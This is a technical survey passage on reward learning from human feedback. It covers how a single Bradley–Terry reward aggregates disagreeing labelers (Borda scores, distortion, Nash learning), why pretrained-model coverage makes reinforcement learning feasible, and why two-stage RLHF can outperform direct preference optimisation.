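Ouyang and colleagues fitted one reward model to the judgments of about 40 labelers, and most comparisons had only one label. The model's input was a prompt and a response, without the labeler's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. This includes the labeler's identity and the criterion the labeler applied, such as helpfulness in one comparison and harmlessness in another.

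A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to labelers who disagree may not describe any of them. Suppose 70 per cent of labelers choose a brief reply over a thorough one 95 per cent of the time, and the other 30 per cent choose the thorough one just as reliably. The brief reply then wins 68 per cent of all comparisons, so its fitted reward is higher by ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75. That gap represents a mild preference for brevity, but every labeler has a strong preference, with a gap of 2.9 in one direction or the other.

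With three responses, the pooled answers may form a cycle that no reward function fits, even if each labeler is consistent. Suppose a third of labelers rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these win rates to show that better features can't remove the problem. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into a part from features that fail to distinguish some responses and a part from contradictions in the pooled preferences. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they separate responses that coarser features had merged and so expose preference cycles among them.

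### The fitted reward follows the Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, the average probability that a response is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their places in each voter's ranking. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly drawn pairs and a reward that can assign any score to each response.

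The reason lies in the condition for the loss to be at its minimum. If p(a, b) is the share of labelers who choose a over b, then for every response a the fitted rewards satisfy

Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) )

where a response counts as winning half the time against itself. The left side is the number of wins in the data and the right side is the number the model predicts. All responses face the same opponents, so the right side depends only on r(a) and rises with it. A response with more wins therefore has a higher reward. (A small penalty on large rewards, which Siththaranjan and colleagues add so that a minimum always exists, doesn't change the order.)

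Suppose 55 per cent of labelers rank A over B over C, and 45 per cent rank B over C over A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Most labelers rank A first, so A beats each rival by a majority, but B has the highest reward. The reward model predicts that labelers will choose B over A 63 per cent of the time, but they do so only 45 per cent of the time. A policy that maximises this reward always answers with B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with five people and three colours, and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

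However, it isn't obviously wrong. B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 45 per cent. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, B is worth 0.725 on average and A only 0.55. But if A's supporters value B at 0, the same as C, and everyone else's values stay the same, B is worth 0.45 and A is better, even though the rankings are identical.

Labelers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely rank B last, B's Borda score falls to 45 per cent and C's rises to 50 per cent, so A comes first with 55 per cent.

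### Which responses labelers compare

B leads only because it always beats C, so the result depends on how often C appears. When labelers compare independent draws from a distribution μ, the fitted reward ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, Σ_b μ(b) p(a, b). In the example, A comes first if C makes up less than a tenth of the draws, and B comes first if C makes up more.

Supervised models wrote most of the responses that labelers compared in 2022. The reward therefore reflected how likely labelers were to prefer a response over what those models tended to write. Using a different supervised model could have reversed the reward's ranking of two responses, even if every labeler's preferences had stayed the same.

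Near-duplicates have a similar effect, since adding copies of C gives B more comparisons that it usually wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) addresses this by weighting comparisons differently in the Bradley–Terry loss. The link with Borda scores also depends on drawing the two responses in each pair independently. If the draw of one affects the draw of the other, the fitted reward need not follow any Borda score.

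### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda score of a response as its percentile among all the responses, by each person's values, averaged over people. A person's favourite response therefore counts the same whether they find it vastly or only slightly better than the rest.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20 per cent of users who could get the grant and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but it loses 80 per cent of comparisons with a reply that leaves it out, so training removes it. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be an advantage, because it stops a few people with extreme views from outweighing everyone else.

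The Borda order matches the order of average values when disagreement acts like random noise that is independent between responses and has the same distribution for each. Otherwise the two orders may differ, even if, in every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many there are.

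### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. A person whose utilities for two responses differ by u chooses the better one with probability σ(su), where s measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. If people choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1 per cent of comparisons, s is ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

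When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is 2.34 for s = 4.6. To see why, suppose 19 per cent of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81 per cent value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's supporters choose it almost every time, and the others reject it only 61 per cent of the time because they have little at stake. A therefore wins about half its comparisons, as does every other response. No method can tell A apart from the rest, yet its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

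Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues obtain these bounds:

| Method | Distortion | For s = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | D | 2.34 |
| RLHF, which follows the Borda score | Above D and at most D² | Between 2.34 and 5.5 |

Nash learning aims for the von Neumann winner, the randomised policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, so no method can do better by this measure. For large s, RLHF's distortion is at least about s, which is twice that of Nash learning.

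The gap widens when the policy has to stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with s, while Nash learning's stays at D. The problem arises when labelers compare responses that the reference policy almost never produces. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example with s = 4.6, 96.5 per cent of people value responses A, B and C at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the rest value B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all comparisons are against C. B beats C 4.4 per cent of the time and A beats C 4.3 per cent of the time, so B gets a slightly higher reward than A. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit rules C out and RLHF selects B. B's average utility is 0.035, compared with 0.21 for A, and in a direct comparison people would choose A over B 71 per cent of the time.

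Nash learning avoids this because its imagined opponent is subject to the same KL limit. The trained policy has to win at least half the time against every policy within the limit, including the one with the highest average utility. That win rate bounds how far the trained policy's average utility can fall below the highest.

The exponential result holds only when there is a large mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. In 2022 the mismatch was probably modest, because supervised models generated most of the compared responses and the reference policy was also a supervised model. How bad RLHF can be when the two match exactly is an open question. These results also describe the worst case over all possible populations, and nobody has measured how much average utility InstructGPT's users lost.

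### Trading one prompt against another

Gölz and colleagues analyse each prompt separately. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that comparisons can fail across prompts even when everyone agrees and nobody makes mistakes. A network can't learn a separate best response to every possible prompt, so training in effect chooses among a limited number of strategies, each of which covers many prompts. This choice resembles an election in which the prompts are the voters and the strategies are the candidates.

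Suppose a model can answer mathematics problems directly or with careful checking, and can't tell in advance which problems need checking. Both styles succeed on nine problems out of ten, where the direct answer is worth 1 and the careful one is worth 0.95 because it is longer. On the tenth, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, while the careful one is still worth 0.95. Careful checking is better on average, by 0.95 to 0.90, but ranks lower on nine problems out of ten. If the direct answer to the tenth problem had only a trivial flaw, the ranking on each problem would be the same, but answering directly would be better on average.

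Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model with m strategies and any training algorithm, there is an objective for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable utility by a factor of order √m. This holds even if the learner can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training, provided the possible prompts far outnumber the strategies and the situations the model can distinguish.

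Wang and colleagues' work on preference-based learning showed that inconsistent answers can reveal the size of a difference in utility if the link function is known. But this doesn't help under every model of inconsistency. If people choose a response worth u over one worth v with probability u/(u + v), utilities of 1 and 0.5 on one prompt produce the same choice probabilities as 0.2 and 0.1 on another. The choices then don't show which prompt matters more, and the shortfall can be of order m.

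Zhao and colleagues tested whether real judgments would penalise careful strategies. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they generated two correct answers, only one of which backtracked to recheck earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human labeler, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The result was similar with the 2022 labeling instructions and with a one-line instruction. Each preference was reasonable on its own, since both answers were correct. The researchers did not train a model on these preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost.

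A few numerical ratings would largely solve the problem in theory. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the shortfall below a constant factor using a number of ratings that grows only as log² m. The 2022 labelers rated responses from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss used only the order of the responses. Such ratings would help only if labelers used the scale consistently across prompts.

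### Other ways to combine judgments

Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. It uses the pairwise win rates directly instead of fitting a reward to them. The policy trains against an opponent that changes during training, so it has no fixed score to maximise. The method also favours majorities. In the example with 55 and 45 per cent, the policy always answers with A, which 45 per cent of labelers rank last.

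Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that without a KL penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the more popular of two responses, even when the two are almost tied. The penalty reduces this effect for RLHF. Suppose 51 per cent of labelers prefer one of two responses and the reference policy gives them equal probability. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy gives the more popular response exactly 51 per cent of the time. With β = 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, it does so 88 per cent of the time. For a 55 per cent majority, that rises to more than 99.9 per cent.

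Kim and colleagues want each response to appear roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. Picking a random person and giving their favourite would achieve this exactly, but those shares can't always be worked out from pairwise win rates. If half of people rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair is tied and nobody's favourite is B. If all six rankings are equally common, every pair is also tied, but B is the favourite of a third of people. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which population shares fit the data and guarantee only a weaker form of proportionality. The trade-off is that a response that majorities prefer to every alternative no longer always wins, though an adjustable setting can shift the balance back towards it.

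| Rule, without a KL penalty | Responses in the 55–45 example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | Always B | 55% get their second choice |
| Nash learning | Always A | 45% get their last choice |
| Exact proportionality | A 55% of the time, B 45% | Either group may get the other's favourite |

Other researchers keep the reward model and change its loss or its data. They want the reward to respect unanimous preferences and, where no cycle prevents it, majority preferences. The Borda score always respects unanimous preferences but not always majority ones, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that rewards linear in fixed features can't always reproduce the Borda order. A fitted linear reward can even reverse a unanimous preference, because comparisons between very different responses dominate the loss and the fit may get a small difference wrong even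 when everyone agrees on it.

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that the reversal can still occur with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. For linear rewards, they show that unanimous preferences are respected if the differences between compared responses have equal length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. Developers can rescale the lengths, but covering thousands of dimensions evenly would be hard. Majority preferences can still lose under these conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the majority should always win, since a shift from 49 to 51 per cent would then reverse the outcome.

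Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, enforce both conditions by adding a separate correction to each response's linear reward. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so only the linear part can score new ones. A second version of the method therefore penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, which makes the corrections larger. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version's linear part violated 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear reward fitted with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They also describe a loss from Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, that weights comparisons by which side has the majority. This loss meets both conditions if the reward can take any form, but developers need to know the majority for each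 pair, which they can't tell from a single label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead try to detect disagreement. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and a cautious policy can then maximise the low end of the range. They tested this on a public dataset in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25 per cent of the time. One version of their model did so 32 per cent of the time by default, but 13 per cent when responses were scored by the low end of the range. With that cautious scoring, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

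### The case for a single reward

Ouyang and colleagues described their models as aligned to a specific group: their labelers, the researchers who wrote the instructions and, less directly, OpenAI's customers. They did not claim to have found a fair way to combine everyone's preferences, and they suggested that later models could adapt to the preferences of different groups. For the narrower aim of matching this group's preferences, the held-out labelers' approval is evidence that the reward did not merely capture the tastes of the people who supplied the training data.

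Xiao and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider mild, RLHF does respect majority preferences and selects a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. According to Dong and colleagues, this result assumes that a single person labels each comparison, as was mostly the case in 2022. The result doesn't contradict the 55–45 example, because there the reward is fitted to the win rates of the whole population.

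How much this mattered for InstructGPT depends on why its labelers disagreed. If they mostly made independent slips, the Borda order would have matched the order of average values, and a single reward would have lost little. If they had lasting differences in taste, a single reward could have favoured some of them at the expense of others. Most comparisons had only one label, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. But much of the improvement over GPT-3 came from attempting the task at all, which nearly every labeler would have preferred. The Borda score preserves preferences that everyone shares.

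## How the pretrained model makes the search feasible

Ouyang and colleagues fitted the whole reward before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues objected to this approach because, without good existing data, the learner has to visit every region where the reward might be high. No learner could do that for text, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. In 2022 the labelers ranked at most 299,000 responses, and the policy wrote another 256,000 during training. Nearly all possible responses are gibberish. Even if 10^400 of them were good, a random string of tokens would be good only once in 10^70 attempts.

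The usual explanation for RLHF's success is that the search starts from a pretrained and fine-tuned model. If such a model writes a good response with probability p, then at least one of n independent responses will be good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Probability that a response is good | Chance of a good one in nine draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 61% | 29 |
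| 1 in 100 | 8.6% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0009% | About 3 million |

Here p is the combined probability of all good responses. A model may give each good 100-token response a probability of 10^−30 and still respond well one time in ten, because there are so many good responses.

The model also doesn't need a success on every prompt, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. If p were one in a thousand for every prompt, the starting policy would write about 256 good responses in 256,000 episodes, and rewarding those would make other good responses more likely. If p were one in a million, it would probably write none.

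### Coverage as a limit on computation

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much work a learner can avoid by starting from a good model. They count the responses for which the learner obtains a reward. Separately, they count the responses it draws from a language model, as a proxy for computing time. Each draw goes through a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns a response with its features. The oracle samples only from the reference policy in the weaker version of the framework, but can sample from any policy the learner might train in the stronger version.

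The policies are linear in the sense that each one multiplies the reference probability of a response by exp(θ · φ(x, y)/β) and rescales. The best KL-penalised policy has this form when the reward is linear in the features. Foster and colleagues compare such a policy to a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

They measure coverage by the largest factor by which the best penalised policy π* raises any response's probability:

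C = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

A large C means poor coverage. It can't exceed e^(R/β), the limit on how far a KL penalty lets any probability rise.

Their lower bound applies to rewards with a range of 1. Any algorithm that works for every problem with coverage C must either obtain rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of at least order

min( C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) )

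where d is the number of features. The proof uses a single prompt. The reference policy nearly always gives the same worthless response, but one time in 100, say, it gives a good one. Some trained policies would give the good response often, but only if their parameters θ point in nearly the right direction, which the learner doesn't know. In a space with many dimensions, a guessed direction is almost never close enough. The learner can try an exponential number of directions, or it can draw from the reference policy about 100 times until the good response appears.

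The bound is weak for the 2022 settings. The largest GPT-3 has 12,288 features in its last layer. With that many features and β = 0.02, the third term is only about 12, and it would take about 125,000 features to match the second term. Ouyang and colleagues trained every parameter, so the last layer's features didn't limit their policy, but it also wasn't a linear model.

Poor coverage increases the computation needed, but not necessarily the number of rewards. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that needs only about d²/ε² rewards however poor the coverage, although nobody knew how to run it in a reasonable time. Its training objective includes a bonus for exploration. PPO has no such bonus, so it finds good responses only when the current policy happens to produce them, which Foster and colleagues call passive exploration. For a similar passive method, online direct preference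 optimisation, the number of rewards can grow in proportion to C.

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both costs under control in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy. It obtains rewards for a pair only if the two responses differ in a direction that the earlier pairs hardly cover. Since there are only d directions, the collection soon stops growing, however many more pairs the algorithm draws.
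2. It fits a reward to the collected data and uses it to filter further draws from the reference policy, accepting high-scoring responses more often. It obtains rewards for the accepted responses, refits and repeats. Where the first phase left a direction poorly covered, it sets the estimated reward difference to zero, so that a wild guess can't dominate the filter.

When ε is at most β, the number of rewards is of order R²d²/(βε), which doesn't depend on coverage. The number of draws is of order C(R²/β²) times the square of the number of rewards. With ten features, R = 1, β = ε = 0.1 and C = 100, that is 10,000 rewards and 10^12 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm matches the lower bound in its dependence on C, but the other factors are very large. The resulting policy also needs about C draws for each response to a user, whereas InstructGPT needs one.

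Coverage can be much better for single tokens than for whole responses. If the best policy doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token response, it raises the probability of the whole response by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm that builds responses token by token, and the computation it needs depends on the per-token factor of 2 instead. The algorithm requires that a linear model can represent the best policy's choice after every possible partial response, which doesn't follow from the reward being linear.

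### Why predicting text produces coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, investigate where coverage comes from. They call a response missed if the model makes it at least N times less probable than the distribution that produced the training data. The coverage profile is the share of responses missed, as a function of N:

Cov_N = P[ π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

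where y is a response drawn from the data distribution. They prove that a small share is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, for best-of-N sampling to succeed when a checker can recognise correct answers.

Because the next-token objective uses logarithms, it keeps down the share of texts that the model makes far less probable than the data distribution does. Suppose a model makes 5 per cent of texts at least 1,000 times less probable. Each of these texts raises the model's loss by at least ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which adds at least 0.35 to the average over all texts. Moving the missing probability to the other 95 per cent lowers the average loss by at most 0.05. Given enough training text, the data distribution would therefore fit better than this model, so a training procedure that finds the best fit would not produce it.

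Chen and colleagues prove that, for a family of models with d parameters trained on n texts, the share missed by the best-fitting model falls roughly as d/n. This bound hardly depends on text length, even though the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model, the part of the loss that training can remove, can grow in proportion to length.

That makes the loss a poor guide to coverage. A general inequality limits the share missed to at most the KL divergence divided by log(N/e). If a model's divergence is 0.1 nats per token, it is 100 nats for a 1,000-token text, and N must reach about 10^435 before the inequality guarantees that the model misses no more than a tenth of texts. The model may do far better than this bound.

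The loss is also an average, while coverage depends on the worst cases. Suppose one model gives every good response a twentieth of its probability in the data. Its divergence is ln 20 ≈ 3 nats, but for N = 100 it misses none of them. Another model is accurate on 90 per cent of good responses but underestimates the probability of each of the rest by a factor of about 500 million. Its divergence is only about 2 nats, yet it misses a tenth of the good responses.

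Chen and colleagues found that in small models trained on a graph reasoning task, the KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage at large N sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. A developer who saves several versions of a model during training and picks the one with the lowest loss may therefore pick a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

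Their theorem requires that the model family contains the data distribution and that training finds the best fit. Practical training only approximates this. For linear models, they show that one pass of plain stochastic gradient descent can miss a share of texts that grows with text length, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. They suspect that the optimiser Adam has a similar benefit but haven't proved it.

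The training data must also contain good responses. Chen and colleagues note that their setting, which separates prompts from responses, is closer to supervised fine-tuning. It assumes that later training uses the same kinds of prompts, but for InstructGPT, labelers wrote most of the demonstration prompts and customers wrote all the prompts for reinforcement learning.

### Prompts that the starting model can't answer

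A model can have good coverage on most prompts and almost none on the rest. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) examine what reinforcement learning can do in each case. In their setting, every prompt has one correct response of N tokens, each chosen from k options, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. The models are linear, and at least one of them can separate each correct token from the alternatives by a clear margin when all earlier tokens are correct.

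If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, a version of policy gradient learns to answer such prompts reliably after a number of reward queries proportional to 1/α. On prompts where the model does no better than picking tokens at random, α is k^−N, where k is the vocabulary size and N is the response length in tokens. Suppose these make up 5 per cent of prompts and α is at least one in 1,000 on the rest. Reducing the error rate to just above 5 per cent then takes on the order of 1,000 queries, multiplied by a factor that depends on how far above 5 per cent the target is. Reducing it clearly below 5 per cent can take on the order of k^N queries, which is more than 10^192 with k = 32 and N = 128, as in one of their experiments.

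Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Their bound counts queries to a learned reward model as well as to the true reward. A reward model saves human labour, but the learner still has to generate the correct response before the reward model can score it. Better supervised training doesn't remove the growth either, because in the worst case a supervised model stays at k^−N on the hardest 5 per cent of prompts until it has roughly enough examples to bring its error rate down to 5 per cent.

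Rewards for each correct step do remove it. The learner can then find the first token in about k attempts, keep it and move on to the second, for a total of order Nk attempts, or 4,096 in the example. The token-by-token algorithm of Foster and colleagues doesn't need such rewards, but it relies on the stronger assumption that its linear model also describes the best choice after a wrong beginning.

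In the experiment, the prompts fell into 32 clusters. At the centres of four clusters, the starting model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12. Those four probabilities stayed near zero through 4,000 training steps when training rewarded only complete answers, but their average rose when it rewarded each step of the answer.

### Experiments that change the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, changed the starting probability directly. They rewarded models for producing one particular line from a film. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the line more likely and another copy to suppress it. They then estimated how often each model produced the line from 10,000 samples:

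| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Raised, before | Raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

All the suppressed copies stayed at zero. The paper's text says the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, although its table gives 10 per cent. The largest model did worst without modification because it never produced the line and so never received a reward.

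Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single competition mathematics problem and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training with a reward for the correct answer raised the unmodified model's success rate from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent. The copy whose starting probability had been raised went from 26.6 to 85.9 per cent. Other factors also matter, since Qwen2-7B began at nearly the same level on the film line and reached 99.9 per cent.

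Partial credit made a large difference. When a language-model judge also rewarded five intermediate steps, the unmodified model reached 92.2 per cent on the mathematics problem. The suppressed copy learned to earn much of the partial credit but never reached the right answer. On the film line, a reward for similarity to the target raised the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50 per cent. But for the copy with a raised probability, the similarity reward worked less well than the exact-match reward, probably because near misses already scored highly.

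A model can have every skill a task requires and still be unable to start learning it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, in 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, Gemma-3-1B reached 48 per cent, while the other two, both Qwen models, stayed at zero.

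Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, according to the training logs. Those few successes were enough to start the learning, which explains the exception. They had not shown up in the results on the test problems.

A small number of demonstrations had the same effect. After Qu gave 100 worked examples of combined operations to Qwen3-1.7B, the model solved 6.4 per cent of test problems per attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 per cent. With 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 75 to 99 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning may have helped in a similar way in 2022, by making useful responses common enough for the preference stage to reinforce them.

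### From checkable answers to human preferences

Most of this evidence concerns answers that a program can check. Chen and colleagues assume rewards of 0 or 1, as do Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, and the experiments by Qu and by Clay and colleagues use tasks with a known solution. Foster and colleagues assume numerical rewards, but they show that their algorithm also works with Bradley–Terry comparisons if it fits the reward by logistic regression. The bound on the number of comparisons then grows by a factor of e^R.

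The basic requirement carries over, because labelers can't prefer a response that no model writes. But the worst cases probably don't apply to most of the 2022 prompts. More than half asked for writing or brainstorming, where many responses are acceptable. A reward model also scores every response, so the policy can improve before it writes an excellent one. If it usually writes responses that score 1 and sometimes writes one that scores 2, it can learn to score 2 regularly and may then start to write some that score 3.

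This resembles the partial credit that made the mathematics problem feasible for the unmodified model, but that credit was designed to be accurate for a single known solution. A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that labelers compared. Good coverage at the start therefore helps in both stages, by giving labelers better responses to compare and by reducing how far the policy has to move.

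None of these papers measures coverage for GPT-3 on the 2022 prompts, but the win rates offer indirect evidence. The supervised baseline beat InstructGPT in 26.6 per cent of comparisons. If it had the same chance of winning on every prompt, at least one of nine supervised responses would beat InstructGPT's 94 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some prompts were harder than others and some of the wins reflect disagreement among labelers. GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt beat InstructGPT in 29 per cent of comparisons, which suggests that the pretrained model could already produce many good responses.

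A direct test would be to draw hundreds of responses per prompt from GPT-3 and from the supervised model, and have labelers compare the best of them with InstructGPT's. The theory can't replace this test because it doesn't predict how often GPT-3 would have answered a customer well. Foster and colleagues take C as given, and Chen and colleagues derive coverage by assuming that good responses are common enough in the training data.

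## Why a reward model and reinforcement learning can beat direct fitting

Ouyang and colleagues trained a policy from comparisons in two stages, first fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. One stage can be enough in principle, because the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty matches each reward function to one policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this link to fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

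### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Solved for the reward, the formula for the best penalised policy π* is

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute the normalising constant Z(x) for text, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels:

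P(y ≻ y′) = σ( β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β log( π*(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ) )

The probability of a labeler's choice now depends only on the policy and the reference policy. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* and applying maximum likelihood to n comparisons gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L(π) = −(1/n) Σ_i log σ( β log( π(y_i | x_i) / π_ref(y_i | x_i) ) − β log( π(y′_i | x_i) / π_ref(y′_i | x_i) ) )

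where y_i is the preferred response and y′_i the rejected one. This is the reward model's loss with β log( π/π_ref ) as the score, which researchers call the policy's implicit reward. Training needs only the policy and the fixed reference policy. It uses no separate reward model or critic, and the policy writes no responses. Each step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with more force when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

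For example, suppose the reference policy gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, 80 per cent of labelers prefer "yes", and β = 0.5. The two-stage method fits a reward gap of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The formula multiplies the odds of "yes" by e^(1.39/0.5) = 16, which raises the probability of "yes" to 94 per cent. Under DPO, 0.5 × ln(π(yes)/π(no)) must equal 1.39, which also gives odds of 16 to 1.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the two methods agree for any number of comparisons under three conditions. The reward model and the policy's implicit reward must express the same set of reward functions, the policy network must be able to represent the best policy, and each method must reach its exact optimum. Kang describes the same equivalence for learners that collect new comparisons in every round.

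In the first experiments, DPO did slightly better than reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36 per cent for DPO and 26 per cent for PPO. But most later comparisons that Swamy and colleagues cite favour the two-stage method.

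### The puzzle and five partial answers

The two-stage method's advantage over direct fitting is surprising, because the reward model is computed from the human comparisons and can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The new responses that the policy generates add no human judgments either, since the reward model scores them. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, each of these steps can lose information but can't create it.

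Swamy and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds in a closely matched comparison. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the Reddit summarisation data. The offline method applied DPO to the human comparisons. The online method first trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same SFT model with one extra layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model scored them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries, with the same settings as in the offline method.

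Online training from the SFT model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. After offline DPO, an online round improved the policy more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. Neither method used PPO, and the online policy generated all its summaries before the round began, so the experiment is only a rough approximation of the 2022 procedure.

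The researchers then considered five possible explanations:

| Possible advantage of the two-stage method | Evidence that it is not the whole explanation |
|---|---|
| The policy's own responses are especially informative | The reward model labels them, so they carry no new human judgments |
| It keeps the policy closer to the reference policy | Both methods used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained |
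| Extra responses make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models can learn from more varied comparisons | Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They were also more accurate on familiar ones, which leaves the cause unexplained |

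The result of the fourth test is less clear than it looks in the table. GPT-4o chose between pairs of summaries written by the SFT model, and both methods used those choices as training data. Online training from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. This supports the first explanation, because the gap disappeared once the fixed comparisons were between the starting policy's own responses. However, a further round of online training on top of the DPO policy still helped.

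### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, that judging summaries well takes a simpler function than writing them well. In their maze example, a reward model has to learn only that reaching the exit without crossing a wall beats everything else, which it can learn from a few varied routes. A policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. Reinforcement learning can find those directions using the reward, while direct fitting has to infer them from the comparisons.

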